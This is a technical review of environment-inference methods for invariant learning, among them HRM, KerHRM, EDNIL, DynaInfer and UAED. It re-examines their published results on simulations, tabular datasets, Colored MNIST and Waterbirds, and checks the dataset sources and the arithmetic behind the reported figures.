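DynaInfer starts with randomly initialized networks. It assigns each trajectory to the environment whose parameters predict it with the smallest error, refits all the parameters using these assignments, and repeats. The procedure resembles both k-means, with networks as cluster centers, and the simplified clustering in HRM's released code.

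Both halves minimize the same objective, so it never increases from one round to the next. Liu, He and colleagues also prove that, if each assignment has finitely many best-fitting parameter settings, every decrease after the first round is at least some positive constant. The objective can then fall only finitely many times. The proof assumes that each refit finds the exact minimum, which ordinary neural network training does not guarantee. The final assignments may still be wrong, because k-means-style procedures can stop at a local optimum.

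HRM's clustering step maximizes a likelihood, while its invariant learning step minimizes a different objective, so progress in one step can undo progress in the other.

### Results with trajectories

Liu, He and colleagues tested DynaInfer on simulations of predators and prey (Lotka–Volterra), reacting chemicals (Gray–Scott) and fluid flow (Navier–Stokes). The datasets were small, with 30 to 36 training trajectories from three to nine environments. The table shows mean squared error on new trajectories from the same environments, using LEADS, an existing method that learns shared and environment-specific functions.

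| Environment labels | Lotka–Volterra | Gray–Scott | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment for all trajectories | 0.0741 | 0.00960 | 0.0671 |
| A separate environment for each trajectory | 0.00049 | 0.00165 | 0.0411 |
| DynaInfer | 0.000079 | 0.000041 | 0.0071 |
| True labels | 0.000070 | 0.000134 | 0.0066 |

DynaInfer came close to the result with true labels on two systems and did better on the third. But with CoDA, another base method, its error on the predator-prey data was six to seven times as large as with true labels. DynaInfer had a lower error than with true labels in two of the nine combinations of system and base method.

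Its assignments converged to the true environments during training. HRM cannot do this in the running example, where it has only one label per point. A trajectory contains many observations from the same environment, which makes it much easier to identify that environment. If the data in the running example came in groups of 20 points from the same source, V would match Y about 19 times in a group from source A and about six times in a group from source B. A threshold of 14 matches would misclassify fewer than one group in a thousand.

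DynaInfer also makes the number of environments easier to choose. It usually performed best when the assumed number was correct, and its performance remained stable when the number was too high. When the number was too low, it did worse than assigning each trajectory its own environment.

DynaInfer uses a loop similar to HRM's but has a different purpose. HRM's predictor needs no information about the test environment, whereas DynaInfer predicts with environment-specific parameters and so has to identify the environment of every test trajectory, which it does from a short initial segment. For new environments, Liu, He and colleagues supplied labels and fine-tuned the environment-specific parameters on data from those environments.

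The shared part is also not an invariant predictor in HRM's sense. If DynaInfer's objective split the individual points of the running example by V, one environment's parameters could predict the label as V and the other's as −V. Both would be right every time, and the shared part would learn nothing, not even the relation between S and the label.

### Learning which transformations to use

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) describes the same circular problem as the HRM paper. Its method, UAED, creates environments by transforming the training examples instead of clustering them. In an image dataset, a transformation might rotate digits or change how often their colors match their labels.

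The user defines the possible transformations, and UAED learns a probability distribution p over their settings. The variant information cannot disappear during training because it comes from the transformations rather than the predictor's features. However, the user has to know what might vary, whereas HRM and EDNIL are meant for cases in which nobody knows this.

UAED works with several existing objectives. With the IRM penalty, it solves

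$$\min_{\theta,\,p}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\Big[R^{a}(\theta) + \eta\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^{a}(w\cdot f_\theta)\big\rVert^2\Big] + \kappa\, D_{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p_0)$$

where a is a transformation setting, R^a is the loss on data transformed with that setting, and η and κ set the strength of the two penalties. The last term keeps p close to a fixed starting distribution p₀. For each batch of data, UAED updates p with the predictor fixed, then updates the predictor with p fixed. It thus alternates, although what it passes between the steps is a distribution over transformations instead of a division of the data.

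The running example shows a weakness in the formula. Let a be the rate at which V agrees with Y. If p concentrates on a = 1, the predictor V has no loss and no IRM penalty. The method should avoid this solution, but it is perfect apart from the last term. The joint minimization favors environments that make prediction easy, and only the last term, which penalizes distance from p₀, keeps p from concentrating on them.

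An ablation by Matymov and colleagues fits this reading. On Colored MNIST, UAED learned a distribution in which color disagrees with the label 35% of the time on average. Without the last term, this rate fell to 20%, making color a better predictor, and accuracy in the worst environment fell from 72.3% to 67.5%. Matymov and colleagues describe the learned environments as ones that challenge the predictor, but p minimizes the penalty, and finding such environments would require maximizing it.

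The full method reached 72.3%, compared with 66.8% for IRM trained on disagreement rates of 10% and 20%. However, IRM reached 72.2% when Matymov and colleagues chose rates of 20% and 80% by hand. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from having environments in which the color relation reverses, however one obtains them. On rotated digits, UAED reached 94.2% and IRM 65.8%, but UAED could train on all the test angles and IRM on only two of them.

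Matymov and colleagues also bound the loss under a different mix of transformations. For a loss between 0 and 1, moving from p to another distribution q raises the expected loss by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)}$$

This bound is loose for large shifts. Suppose p gives equal probability to two kinds of environment, one where V is right 80% of the time and one where it is right 20% of the time. If the test data come entirely from the second kind, the bound allows an increase of 0.59. It gives no guarantee for a setting outside the support of p.

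### Alternating and one-time methods

EIIL and the one-pass versions of HRM and KerHRM infer the environments once and then train the predictor. The other methods alternate between these two steps, but differ in the information they pass from one step to the other.

| Method | What it divides | Where the variant information remains | What returns to the environment step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Data points | Rejected columns | The reversed mask |
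| KerHRM | Data points | Features after the projection | The invariant direction |
| EDNIL | Data points | A separate network | The invariant predictor's losses |
| DynaInfer | Whole trajectories | Environment-specific parameters | The refitted model |
| UAED | Nothing; it weights transformations | Transformations chosen by the user | The predictor's losses and penalties |
| EIIL | Data points | A fixed reference model | Nothing |

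DynaInfer and UAED each use one objective for both steps. This suits DynaInfer, whose final model should fit every environment as closely as possible. But sharing an objective conflicts with the goal of exposing unstable features, because the environments that lower the predictor's loss most may be the ones in which those features work best. EDNIL avoids this conflict by leaving Φ out of its diversification loss, but it loses the guarantee that a shared objective provides.

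## Results on simulated and tabular data

In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested HRM on two simulations and three tabular datasets. They knew which features were invariant only in the simulations. They compared HRM with ERM, EIIL, IRM and distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the largest loss over all distributions close to the training distribution. They gave environment labels only to IRM.

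### Simulation with selection bias

In the first simulation, the label depends on the invariant features through a linear part, a product of three features and noise:

$$Y = f(S) + \varepsilon, \qquad f(S) = \theta\cdot S + S_1 S_2 S_3$$

The variant features start out unrelated to the label. Liu and colleagues create a relation by discarding data points. They keep each point with probability

$$|r|^{-5\,|f(S) - \mathrm{sign}(r)\,V_b|}$$

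where V_b is one of the variant features and r identifies the environment. With r = 1.9, a point stays for certain if V_b equals f(S), but with a probability of only 0.04 if the two differ by 1. The remaining points therefore show a strong positive correlation between V_b and the label. A negative r favors points where V_b is close to −f(S), which reverses the correlation. With r = −1.1 the selection is much weaker, because a distance of 1 still leaves a probability of 0.62.

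The training set has 2,000 points, 95% from an environment with r = 1.9 and 5% from one with r = −1.1. In the ten test environments, r is between −3 and 3. The table shows averages over ten runs with ten features, one of which is V_b.

| Method | Mean error | Standard deviation across environments | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.510 | 0.108 | 0.608 |
| DRO | 0.512 | 0.111 | 0.625 |
| EIIL | 0.507 | 0.102 | 0.613 |
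| IRM with true labels | 0.456 | 0.015 | 0.472 |
| HRM | 0.449 | 0.010 | 0.465 |

HRM removes almost all the variation between environments. IRM does nearly as well, with a mean error only 0.007 higher. The standard deviations measure variation across test environments, not runs, so we cannot tell from them whether this gap exceeds random variation between runs.

All methods fit linear regressions, which cannot represent the product S₁S₂S₃. ERM uses V_b only as a substitute for this missing product. The selection depends on S and V_b but not on the noise, so V_b contains no information about the label once all of S is known. The simulation therefore satisfies the sufficiency assumption, unlike the running example. With enough data, ERM with a model that could represent the product would ignore V_b, so the shift hurts ERM only because its model is too simple.

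HRM's mean error hardly changed with the strength of the bias. When r in the larger training environment rose from 1.5 to 2.3, ERM's mean error rose from 0.476 to 0.532, while HRM's stayed between 0.447 and 0.449. Liu and colleagues also kept the smaller environment at 100 points and increased the total from 1,000 to 4,000. ERM's error rose from 0.477 to 0.547, but HRM's did not rise, even though the smaller environment then made up only 2.5% of the data.

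Selecting on several variant features at once was harder for HRM. Its standard deviation across environments rose from 0.011 with one such feature to 0.057 with five, which was similar to IRM's 0.061 with five.

### Simulation in which the label causes V

In the second simulation, the variant features V are effects of the label Y. Each is a multiple of Y plus noise, and the amount of noise depends on which of several Gaussian groups the point belongs to. The environments mix these groups in different proportions, so the relation between V and Y weakens from the first environment to the tenth but never reverses. Training uses the first three environments.

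The table gives the errors in the first and last environments for nine invariant features and one variant feature. The last column is for five of each.

| Method | First training environment | Furthest test environment | Furthest test environment, five variant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.290 | 0.689 | 0.980 |
| DRO | 0.289 | 0.739 | 1.028 |
| EIIL | 0.075 | 1.884 | 3.512 |
| IRM with true labels | 0.306 | 0.392 | 0.504 |
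| HRM | 0.317 | 0.320 | 0.335 |

The label's noise explains much of this pattern. If the 0.3 that Liu and colleagues give for the noise is its variance, no predictor based on S alone can have a mean squared error below 0.30. The product of three features, which has a coefficient of 0.1, adds about 0.01 to a linear model's error. HRM's errors in the ten environments lie between 0.314 and 0.322, so using the invariant features better could reduce them by almost nothing.

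EIIL's training error of 0.075 is far below this limit. It can only get that low by using V, which reflects the label's noise because the label causes V. This reliance on V gives EIIL the largest error when V becomes noisier. The gap between IRM and HRM, 0.072 with one variant feature and 0.169 with five, is also larger here than in the first simulation. But the one-pass version of HRM did worse than ERM in all ten environments of the first setting.

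### Car insurance, income and house prices

The tabular datasets differ in how much of the shift is natural.

| Task | Training data | Test data | Source of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a person buys car insurance | Sex correlated with buying | The correlation reversed, at five strengths | Imposed by selecting records |
| Whether income exceeds $50,000 (Adult) | 693 people from one demographic group and 200 from another | Ten groups defined by sex and race | Natural differences between groups, with a chosen training mix |
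| House price | Houses built from 1900 to 1919 | Five later construction periods | Natural |

According to Liu and colleagues, HRM had the best result in 16 of 18 test environments. The total of 18 matches five insurance settings, five construction periods and the eight Adult groups that were absent from training. They plot the scores instead of listing them, so the main summary is a count of wins, which gives a narrow win the same weight as a large one.

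The insurance test is the least informative about real data, because its selection procedure creates the kind of unstable feature that HRM is designed to reject. The Adult test uses real differences between groups, but it is small, with 893 training points. The house price test is the closest to an ordinary problem, where nobody has arranged for a particular feature to change.

For IRM, Liu and colleagues split the training houses by decade into two environments. They describe IRM's environment labels as perfect, which is reasonable for the simulations. For the houses, the 1910 boundary is arbitrary, and there is no reason to think the relation between a house's features and its price changed that year.

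### Which house price data

The HRM paper describes the houses as sales in King County, USA, but its footnote links to a Kaggle competition called "House Prices: Advanced Regression Techniques". O'Reilly uses the competition's data in a textbook chapter and identifies it as the Ames Housing dataset from Iowa, with 79 explanatory variables. In *Ames Housing Data Set*, De Cock says he compiled 2,930 observations with the help of the city assessor in Ames.

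The King County data are a different collection. OpenML's *house_sales* (2019) lists 21,613 sales with 19 features, and moderndive's *House Sales in King County, USA* traces them to another Kaggle page. Liu and colleagues report 17 predictive variables, which is much closer to 19 than to 79. The KerHRM paper repeats the footnote but gives construction dates between 1900 and 2015, which fits the King County sales because they run until May 2015. The text is therefore probably right and the link wrong.

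The difference matters for repeating the experiment because one collection is seven times the size of the other. It also affects what the shift means. Liu and colleagues suggest that pricing may change over time, but all the King County sales were made between May 2014 and May 2015. If they used those data, the test compares older and newer houses in the same market, not past and present prices.

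### KerHRM on scrambled features

The KerHRM paper tests classification on data with five invariant and five variant features. The invariant features are noisy copies of the label Y, and the variant features are noisy copies of an attribute that agrees with Y at a rate that depends on the environment. A random rotation then mixes all ten features, so no mask can separate the invariant ones from the variant ones.

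The attribute agrees with the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data, at a rate r₂ in the other half, and 10% of the time in the test data. The table shows test accuracy averaged over ten runs.

| Method | r₂ = 0.70 | r₂ = 0.75 | r₂ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 40.0% | 32.5% | 25.4% |
| DRO | 47.3% | 43.2% | 39.5% |
| EIIL | 52.3% | 47.0% | 46.3% |
| HRM | 54.3% | 51.9% | 48.8% |
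| IRM with true labels | 60.6% | 54.4% | 40.1% |
| KerHRM | 72.4% | 68.6% | 69.3% |

HRM performs about as well as guessing, as expected when every column contains both kinds of feature. IRM gets worse as r₂ rises because the two training environments become more alike. KerHRM depends less on r₂ because it can form groups that differ more than the original environments do.

The distribution of the features also limits how accurate an invariant predictor can be. The paper's appendix gives the variance of S as 3.0. With that variance, averaging the five invariant features would predict the label correctly 90% of the time, and the best classifier would reach 94% training accuracy at r₂ = 0.80. ERM's reported training accuracy is only 87.5%.

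The figures agree much better if 3.0 is the standard deviation. The best possible training accuracies for the three values of r₂ are then 84.8%, 86.2% and 87.7%, and ERM reached 85.0%, 86.2% and 87.5%. S alone would then predict the label correctly 77% of the time. KerHRM is five to nine points less accurate than that, so it removes most, but not all, of the harm from the variant features.

### Where plain HRM does better

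A second KerHRM experiment repeats the regression with selection bias, using 1,000 points from one environment and 100 from another. The product of three invariant features has a coefficient of 5 instead of 1, and all the test environments reverse the correlation. The selection also uses the label with its noise instead of f(S), so the relation between S and the label differs slightly between environments.

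The table shows mean squared errors with and without scrambling.

| Method | Unscrambled, r = 1.5 | Unscrambled, r = 1.9 | Unscrambled, r = 2.3 | Scrambled, r = 1.5 | Scrambled, r = 1.9 | Scrambled, r = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 5.056 | 5.442 | 5.503 | 5.059 | 5.285 | 5.478 |
| IRM with true labels | 3.873 | 4.536 | 4.509 | 4.269 | 4.477 | 4.392 |
| HRM | 3.625 | 3.901 | 4.017 | 4.397 | 4.801 | 4.721 |
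| KerHRM | 4.112 | 3.659 | 3.409 | 4.122 | 3.375 | 3.473 |

HRM has the lowest error when the features are unscrambled and r = 1.5. It beats IRM in all three unscrambled settings but loses to it in all three scrambled ones. The mask helps HRM when the columns already separate S from V, but not when a rotation mixes them.

Scrambling gives a rough idea of the random variation in these averages. A network with random initial weights should do about equally well on rotated inputs, since its first layer already forms random combinations of the columns. Yet KerHRM's error at r = 1.9 differs by 0.28 between the two halves of the table, and IRM's at r = 1.5 differs by 0.40. HRM's lead of 0.49 over KerHRM at r = 1.5 is only slightly larger than the 0.40 difference. KerHRM's lead of 0.24 at r = 1.9 could easily be chance, but its lead of 0.61 at r = 2.3 is harder to attribute to chance.

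### Does HRM beat IRM because of its environments?

Both papers emphasize that their methods outperform IRM even though IRM receives environment labels. Liu and colleagues conclude that manual labels are limited and that HRM makes better use of the heterogeneity in the data. However, besides using different environments, HRM replaces the IRM penalty with the gradient variance penalty and selects features with a mask. KerHRM replaces the mask with a direction in the space of tangent features.

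Separating these effects would take four experiments, of which the two papers report two.

| | True environments | Learned environments |
|---|---|---|
| IRM penalty, no mask | Reported as IRM | Not reported |
| HRM's invariant learning step | Not reported | Reported as HRM |

The most important missing experiment would run HRM's own invariant learning step on the true environment labels. If that step did as well as the full method, the learned environments would not be the reason for the gain. Neither paper includes this test for its method.

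The running example shows that HRM can beat IRM even when its learned environments add nothing. Suppose both methods receive the true sources A and B, equally weighted. With λ = 1 and α = 0.05, the objective of HRM's invariant learning step is 0.89 if it uses only S and more than 1.8 if it uses V alone or both features. HRM therefore chooses the predictor 0.4·S, which it also finds with the learned clusters.

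IRM on the same two sources keeps some weight on V, because a small weight lowers the average loss and adds little to the penalty. The best weights are about 0.41 on S and 0.14 on V at λ = 1, and the weight on V is still about 0.03 at λ = 10. If V then agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the IRM predictor with λ = 1 has a squared error of 1.04, compared with 0.84 for HRM. Both methods used the same labels, so this difference comes from the mask.

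Some of the published results fit this explanation. In the selection-bias simulation, the gap between the mean errors of IRM and HRM grows from 0.007 with 10 features to 0.018 with 20 and 0.035 with 40. A mask should help more when there are more features to remove. But the number of biased features also grows, from one to four, so the environments could also contribute to the widening gap.

Learned environments can still be better than recorded ones. Creager and colleagues found that EIIL's inferred environments gave slightly higher accuracy on Colored MNIST than the supplied environment labels. This result does not show how much learned environments contribute to HRM's performance on tabular data.

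### Later reruns

Lin, Zhu and Cui tested HRM again in *ZIN* (2022). Cui also co-wrote the HRM paper, so the test is not fully independent. In their simulation, an invariant feature predicts a binary label correctly 80% or 90% of the time, while the reliability of a variant feature changes over time. HRM's mean accuracy was 50% in all six settings, the same as guessing. When the invariant feature was right 90% of the time, IRM with true environment labels reached between 84% and 88%.

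Lin, Zhu and Cui do not explain the failure. The clustering step may have split the data by label, which would lead the invariant learning step to discard every feature and predict a constant. Too strong a penalty would have the same effect.

They give numbers for their house price test, where the HRM paper has only graphs. They trained on houses built from 1900 to 1950 and tested on those built from 1951 to 2000. They normalized prices among houses built in the same year to remove general price differences. Their paper also mentions 17 variables and links to the Ames competition.

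| Method | Training error | Mean test error | Worst test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.114 | 0.476 | 0.670 |
| IRM with five construction periods | 0.133 | 0.446 | 0.682 |
| EIIL | 0.684 | 0.963 | 1.391 |
| HRM | 0.347 | 0.462 | 0.572 |
| ZIN | 0.228 | 0.334 | 0.482 |

HRM's mean test error is only 3% below ERM's, and IRM's is lower still. HRM improves more on ERM in the worst period, where its error is 15% lower. ZIN does better on both measures by using the construction year to divide the data.

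When HRM received the construction year as an additional input, its mean error fell to 0.422, but its worst error rose to 0.587. *ZIN* describes the extra information as harmful to HRM, which is true only of the worst error.

Huang and colleagues provide a more independent test of KerHRM in their evaluation of EDNIL. They resampled the Adult data so that 90% of men and 10% of women had a high income in training, regardless of race. The records are real, but the resampling imposes the shift. Their test sets keep, remove or reverse this association between sex and income.

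| Method | Accuracy, association kept | Accuracy, association removed | Accuracy, association reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.4% | 66.8% | 40.7% |
| EIIL | 76.2% | 73.5% | 70.2% |
| KerHRM, all ten runs | 82.4% | 75.1% | 67.9% |
| KerHRM, best five runs | 81.2% | 78.5% | 75.6% |
| EDNIL | 80.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| IRM with ideal environments | 79.9% | 79.3% | 78.8% |

KerHRM improves greatly on ERM under the reversed association, but its results depend heavily on the random seed. The standard deviation across runs is 9.3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for EDNIL. KerHRM's best five runs come close to EDNIL, but a user without test data from the new distribution would not know which runs to keep.

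EDNIL trains its predictor with the IRM penalty, so comparing it with IRM comes closer to isolating the effect of the environments. The two differ by only 1.3 points when the association is reversed. But Huang and colleagues built IRM's environments from the known association with sex and race, so the comparison shows that learned environments can approach ideal ones, not that they are better than recorded labels.

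Huang and colleagues also repeated the scrambled regression at r = 2.3. Their mean errors for KerHRM and ERM were close to those in the KerHRM paper (3.526 versus 3.473 for KerHRM). But EIIL's error fell from 5.294 to 3.623, almost as low as KerHRM's. KerHRM's large lead over EIIL in the original table therefore seems to depend on how Liu and colleagues implemented or tuned EIIL. EDNIL's mean error was 2.218.

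### Recent benchmarks for tabular data

Newer studies of tabular shift are more careful about comparing methods that receive different information. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026) tests its method, ECTR, on house prices over time and on demographic groups in the Adult data. It reports methods that use observed environments separately from those that infer them, while the HRM and KerHRM papers rank both kinds together. Its main tables compare ECTR with the methods it builds on, so they do not show where HRM would rank.

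An additional experiment with ECTR combines a strong reversal of the misleading correlation with noisier features, and uses five random seeds that also change the data. Accuracy in the worst environment was 42.3% ± 22.1 points for ECTR and 39.9% ± 23.9 points for a competing method, RDM, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. If HRM's worst-case errors varied as much, its narrow lead over IRM in the first simulation would mean little, but the published tables don't include the variation between runs.

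*Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning* (2025) uses more data, 16 public datasets, but addresses a different problem. It splits each dataset along individual features and keeps the dataset only if a statistical test finds that the distribution of some feature has changed. Its ten competing methods transform the features before a random forest makes the predictions. A method can do well on this benchmark without handling changes in the relation between the features and the label, which are the changes HRM is designed to handle.

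Two earlier studies give reasons to doubt that invariant learning helps much on real tables. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), a large comparison that included robust and domain generalization methods, concluded that better accuracy on the training distribution was likely to improve accuracy under shift. HRM usually loses some of that accuracy. In the house price test by Lin, Zhu and Cui, HRM had three times the training error of ERM and improved the mean test error by 3%.

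*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) studies changes in the label's distribution given the inputs, the kind of shift HRM targets. It cites earlier findings that robust, balancing and invariant learning methods were ineffective against real tabular shifts. Its own experiments include five DRO methods but no invariant learning methods, on the grounds that these need several training environments. HRM and KerHRM were designed to remove that requirement, so this reason does not apply to them.

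## Results on image data

HRM's mask works only if each input column is either invariant or variant, which is not true of pixels. The image experiments therefore mainly cover KerHRM and EDNIL, which do not depend on the raw columns. Most of the scores come from Colored MNIST, where the experimenter sets how often color and label agree.

### KerHRM on Colored MNIST

Liu and colleagues tested KerHRM on a small version of the dataset. Digits 0 to 4 are labeled 0 and digits 5 to 9 are labeled 1, except that a random 20% of the labels are wrong. Each digit is red or green. The color does not match the label in 10% of the images in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% at test. Each environment has 2,500 images. IRM received the two training environments separately, and the other methods received them as one pool of 5,000 images.

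Shape corresponds to S in the running example, and color corresponds to V. Shape predicts the label correctly 80% of the time everywhere, while color does so 85% of the time in the pooled data and 10% of the time at test.

The paper describes the coloring before the label noise, but its results are only possible if the noise was added first. If the noise came last, it would be independent of the image, and even a classifier that misread every digit would match the 20% of labels that had flipped. ERM's test accuracy was 10.6%, well below that 20% minimum.

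The table gives the average accuracy over five runs. The last two columns are estimates derived from the first two.

| Method | Training | Test | Color matches label | Color contradicts label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.5% | 10.6% | 99% | 1% |
| DRO | 64.4% | 41.9% | 69% | 39% |
| EIIL | 77.7% | 54.2% | 82% | 51% |
| HRM | 83.5% | 28.2% | 95% | 21% |
| IRM with true labels | 76.6% | 46.8% | 83% | 43% |
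| KerHRM | 65.4% | 64.8% | 66% | 65% |
| Perfect use of shape alone | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80% | 80% |

To get the estimates, write a for a method's accuracy on images where the color matches the label and b for its accuracy on the rest. The two kinds of image make up 85% and 15% of the training data, and 10% and 90% of the test data:

$$\text{training} = 0.85\,a + 0.15\,b, \qquad \text{test} = 0.10\,a + 0.90\,b$$

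Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of 0.75(a − b). The calculation assumes a method does equally well on training and test images of the same kind, so it is rough for methods that overfit.

### What the small gap shows

KerHRM's accuracy drops by only 0.6 points from training to test, which implies that its accuracy when the color helps is within one point of its accuracy when the color misleads. HRM, whose mask cannot separate color from shape, relies on color nearly as much as ERM does.

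A small gap does not make a predictor useful, because a predictor that ignores its input scores 50% under every shift in the running example and so has no gap. KerHRM's 64.8% is about halfway between guessing and the ceiling of 80%.

A method with low training accuracy can still have a large gap between training and test accuracy. DRO's training accuracy is one point below KerHRM's, but its test accuracy is 23 points lower. KerHRM's advantage thus comes from which information it stopped using. A one-pass version of KerHRM, which still used color, scored 29.6% at test.

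### The 15 points below the ceiling

Since KerHRM hardly uses color, most of its remaining error must come from misreading the digits. If a network assigns a digit to the correct half of the range with probability p, its accuracy on the noisy labels is

$$0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1 - p) = 0.2 + 0.6\,p$$

A score of 64.8% gives a p of about 0.75, so KerHRM's network puts roughly one digit in four in the wrong group (0–4 or 5–9).

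The training set may explain part of this, since it has only 5,000 images and a fifth of their labels are wrong. But a network that lacks data usually does much better on its training images than on new ones, while KerHRM does equally badly on both. The method may also restrict the network too much. It keeps only 10 to 25 dimensions, and if these contain little information about shape, so does the direction it computes from them.

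Training the same network on the same 5,000 images in gray would distinguish between these explanations. A score near 65% would point to the data, and a score near 80% would point to the method. The published table does not include this comparison.

### Why IRM scored lower than in its own paper

IRM reached 46.8% accuracy here, compared with 66.9% in the experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues. The drop is surprising at first because the original dataset has 25% label noise, which limits a shape-based predictor to 75%.

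The two papers chose IRM's settings differently. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments. *Fishr* (2021), which reuses the settings for another invariant learning method, reports that the search took 50 trials. The selected network used a penalty weight of about 91,000, applied after 190 warm-up steps.

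Liu and colleagues did not use test data to choose settings. For IRM, they maximized the minimum accuracy over validation images from the two training environments. This is the more realistic procedure, but it cannot identify the right predictor on this dataset:

| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment | Minimum without test | Minimum with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
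| Color only | 90% | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Shape only, no misread digits | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the test environment is excluded, predicting from color works as well as perfect digit recognition and better than any network that misreads some digits, but it is by far the worst of the three once that environment is included.

The choice of settings is thus a likely reason for the lower score, but Liu and colleagues also used a tenth as many training images, a different amount of label noise and a different network. No experiment changes the selection rule alone, so its share of the 20-point difference is unknown.

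KerHRM's lead over IRM is therefore weak evidence that learned environments are better than recorded ones. Model selection also affects invariant learning on other images. Creager and colleagues cite a comparison across several image classification tasks in which neither IRM nor other invariant learners consistently beat ERM once models were selected carefully and fairly.

### KerHRM and EDNIL on the same task

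In 2023, Huang and colleagues published a second test on Colored MNIST with the same label noise and the same pooled color noise. ERM, EIIL, IRM and EDNIL used all 50,000 training images and a network with two hidden layers of 390 units. They trained KerHRM on only 5,000 images because it is computationally demanding, and gave it one hidden layer of 1,024 units, as its authors recommended. They did not run plain HRM because they considered KerHRM its nonlinear replacement.

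The table shows test accuracy at three rates of disagreement between color and label. IRM received ideal environments, one with all the images whose color matches the label and one with the rest.

| Method | Training images | 10% disagreement | 50% disagreement | 90% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50,000 | 88.4% | 55.0% | 21.7% |
| EIIL | 50,000 | 79.6% | 71.7% | 63.1% |
| KerHRM, all ten runs | 5,000 | 74.3% | 66.2% | 58.0% |
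| KerHRM, best five runs | 5,000 | 71.3% | 68.5% | 66.1% |
| EDNIL | 50,000 | 77.7% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| IRM with ideal environments | 50,000 | 77.8% | 76.8% | 75.2% |

EDNIL matches IRM to within a tenth of a point in every column. Its 76.8% in the middle column, where color is useless, corresponds to a p of about 0.95. A network can therefore learn to ignore color and still classify most of the digits correctly.

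EDNIL leads EIIL by 12 points in the hardest case, and the comparison is fair because both had the same images and the same type of network. The comparison with KerHRM is less fair. EDNIL leads KerHRM's best five runs by 9 points, but the larger training set and different network could account for much of that lead, since EIIL scores 9 points higher here than in the KerHRM paper and ERM scores 11 points higher.

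The two papers also differ on how stable KerHRM is. Liu and colleagues omitted the variance between runs because they considered it relatively small for all methods. Huang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 11.5 points for KerHRM in the hardest case, compared with 0.4 for EDNIL.

In their two rows for KerHRM, all ten runs average 58.0% and the best five average 66.1%, so the other five average 49.9%. At 10% disagreement, those other five average 77.3%. A constant prediction would score about 50% in both cases, so these runs had not collapsed to one. They still used color, with an accuracy of about 81% where it matched the label and 46% where it did not. The original score of 64.8% is close to the average of the best five runs.

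### Birds and backgrounds

Waterbirds is closer to an ordinary image task. The model must tell landbirds from waterbirds in images made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto photographs of land or water. Most training images show a bird on its matching background. Creager and colleagues count only 56 waterbirds on land among the 4,795 training images.

Researchers usually judge methods on this dataset by worst-group accuracy. They group the test images by bird and background and report the lowest group accuracy, which is generally for waterbirds on land. Average accuracy can be high even when worst-group accuracy is low. In the experiment by Creager and colleagues, ERM's test accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.3% on the worst group.

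Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-34 with each method. They again left out KerHRM because of the computation it requires, so EDNIL is the only alternating method in the table.

| Method | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.4% | 91.4% | 90.9% | 72.8% ± 1.0 |
| EIIL | 99.4% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 68.6% ± 5.4 |
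| EDNIL | 98.5% | 89.9% | 90.3% | 78.6% ± 4.3 |
| IRM with ideal environments | 98.0% | 90.6% | 89.5% | 83.2% ± 2.2 |

EDNIL gains 5.8 points over ERM on waterbirds on land and loses at most 1.5 points on any other group. Ideal environments would add another 4.6 points. Inferring environments is therefore harder here than on Colored MNIST, where learned environments were as good as ideal ones. EDNIL's standard deviation is 4.3 points, so a single run could easily score close to ERM.

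Scores for the same method differ widely between papers. Creager and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% for EIIL, 10 points above its score in this table. They used the environments inferred by EIIL as the groups for GroupDRO, a method that minimizes the largest loss among a given set of groups. They also found that EIIL worked better when its reference model was not fully trained, probably because networks learn the background first.

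ERM scores 12.5 points higher in the later experiment. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues added the original validation images to the training data. In those images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the merged data contain more waterbirds on land. EDNIL's 78.6% is therefore not comparable with EIIL's earlier 78.7%, which was an 18.4-point gain over a much weaker ERM baseline.

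### Flexible networks can hide the environments

The success of early reference models points to a problem for HRM's clustering step, which identifies environments by prediction errors, such as those on the 20% of points in the running example where V is wrong. In the experiment by Creager and colleagues, ERM classified every Waterbirds training image correctly. If a network has memorized the rare images, it makes no errors on them that the clustering step could use to find them.

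A flexible cluster model would have the same problem. In the running example, a single cluster whose model had memorized every label would have an average log-likelihood of 0, apart from the shared constant, compared with −0.50 for the split by V. The likelihood would then be higher without a split into environments.

KerHRM's linear model on 10 to 25 features cannot memorize thousands of labels, but EDNIL's encoder could in principle. Huang and colleagues varied the number of ERM training steps before environment inference on Waterbirds. EDNIL's results stayed consistent, while EIIL's did not. EIIL's validation accuracy was slightly higher with a 500-step reference model than with a 100-step one (95.8% versus 94.7%). Test performance differed considerably between the two, so validation accuracy was a poor guide to how long to train the reference model.

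### Results with and without group labels

Tests of HRM, KerHRM and EDNIL on natural images seem to be rare, but tests of other methods show how much there is to gain. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) used Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of faces, to compare methods given the group label of every training image with methods given only some of the labels or none.

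| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60% | 45% |
| DRO without group labels | 65% | 39% |
| GroupDRO with some group labels | 44% | 40% |
| The paper's own method, with some group labels | 65% | 49% |
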